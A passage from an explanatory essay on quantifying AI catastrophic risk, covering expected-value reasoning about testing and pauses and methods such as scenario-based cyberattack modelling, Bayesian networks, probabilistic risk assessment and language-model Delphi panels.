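A second warning with the same error rates would raise 5.8% to 15.5%, but only if it were independent of the first. Many warnings about AI repeat the arguments of a few writers, so a statement with hundreds of signatures is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate discoveries would be. (The signatures do show that informed people found the arguments convincing.)

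A small probability can still justify action. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a testing programme that costs $10 billion would remove a fiftieth of the risk. The benefit is:

risk × 1/50 × $100 trillion

At a risk of 5.8%, the programme's expected benefit is about $115 billion. It pays for itself at any risk above 0.5%, so people who believe 2.4% and people who believe 25% can both support it without settling their disagreement. A long pause in AI development that cost $5 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10%, so the decision to pause would depend on which estimate is right.

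This reasoning goes wrong when someone treats the loss as infinite, for example by counting every future person who might have lived. Any probability above zero would then justify any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is fair for a risk of one in a trillion, because an equally tiny chance that the precaution causes the disaster could cancel the argument, but not for a risk of several percent, since people routinely insure their homes against much less likely losses.

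### Attempts to build AI risk models

Regulators have started to ask for more than verbal arguments. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and experts have not agreed on what it is.

One approach estimates the harm from particular scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed it mainly for cyberattacks:

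1. Choose scenarios that represent the whole danger, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Divide each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements that indicate how much AI helps, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how those scores would change each number.
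6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times, to get a range for the total damage.

In an invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $40 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to six per group and the success rate to 15%, the total becomes $90 million. Setting out the numbers this way lets critics dispute a particular input. Murray and colleagues also point out that "AI will significantly increase damage" is hard to disprove, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase will look wrong if annual damage stays flat.

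As with backup generators, multiplying the chances for each step gives the wrong answer if the steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill. A Bayesian network can account for shared causes. It is a diagram of causes and effects, with a probability for each effect under every combination of its direct causes, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so an event with ten such causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts struggle to estimate even a few well.

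Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. Assessors systematically examine a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, then trace how each might lead to harm. They place likelihoods in broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. Bands avoid false precision when data are scarce, but they can't rank two risks that fall in the same band. PRA works best when engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues think large language models fit this condition poorly, because people use them for almost anything and the models' mistakes can be hard to spot.

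All three methods still depend heavily on numerical judgements. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the open problems, which include how to structure a model, which dangers it should cover, how to combine different kinds of evidence, and who should build and maintain it. The hardest is probably checking whether a model's results are right. Analysts can compare cybercrime forecasts with actual damage every year. The lack of recent biological attacks gives only an upper limit on how often they happen, and there are no cases of a permanent loss of control to check a forecast against.

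Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose an indirect test. A method that produces good estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and should do worse when it gets less evidence. They applied the test to panels of language models playing the experts in a Delphi study. The panels made a single round of estimates of how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. The two leading models missed by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents missed by 12 to 20. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, which is what should happen when a good method gets less evidence.

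The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the test. The panels agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, but language models learn from much of the same literature experts read, so both could miss the same thing, as the ozone models did. The success rate of a hacking program is also very different from the chance that humanity loses control of AI, so a method could pass these tests and still be far off in estimating that chance.
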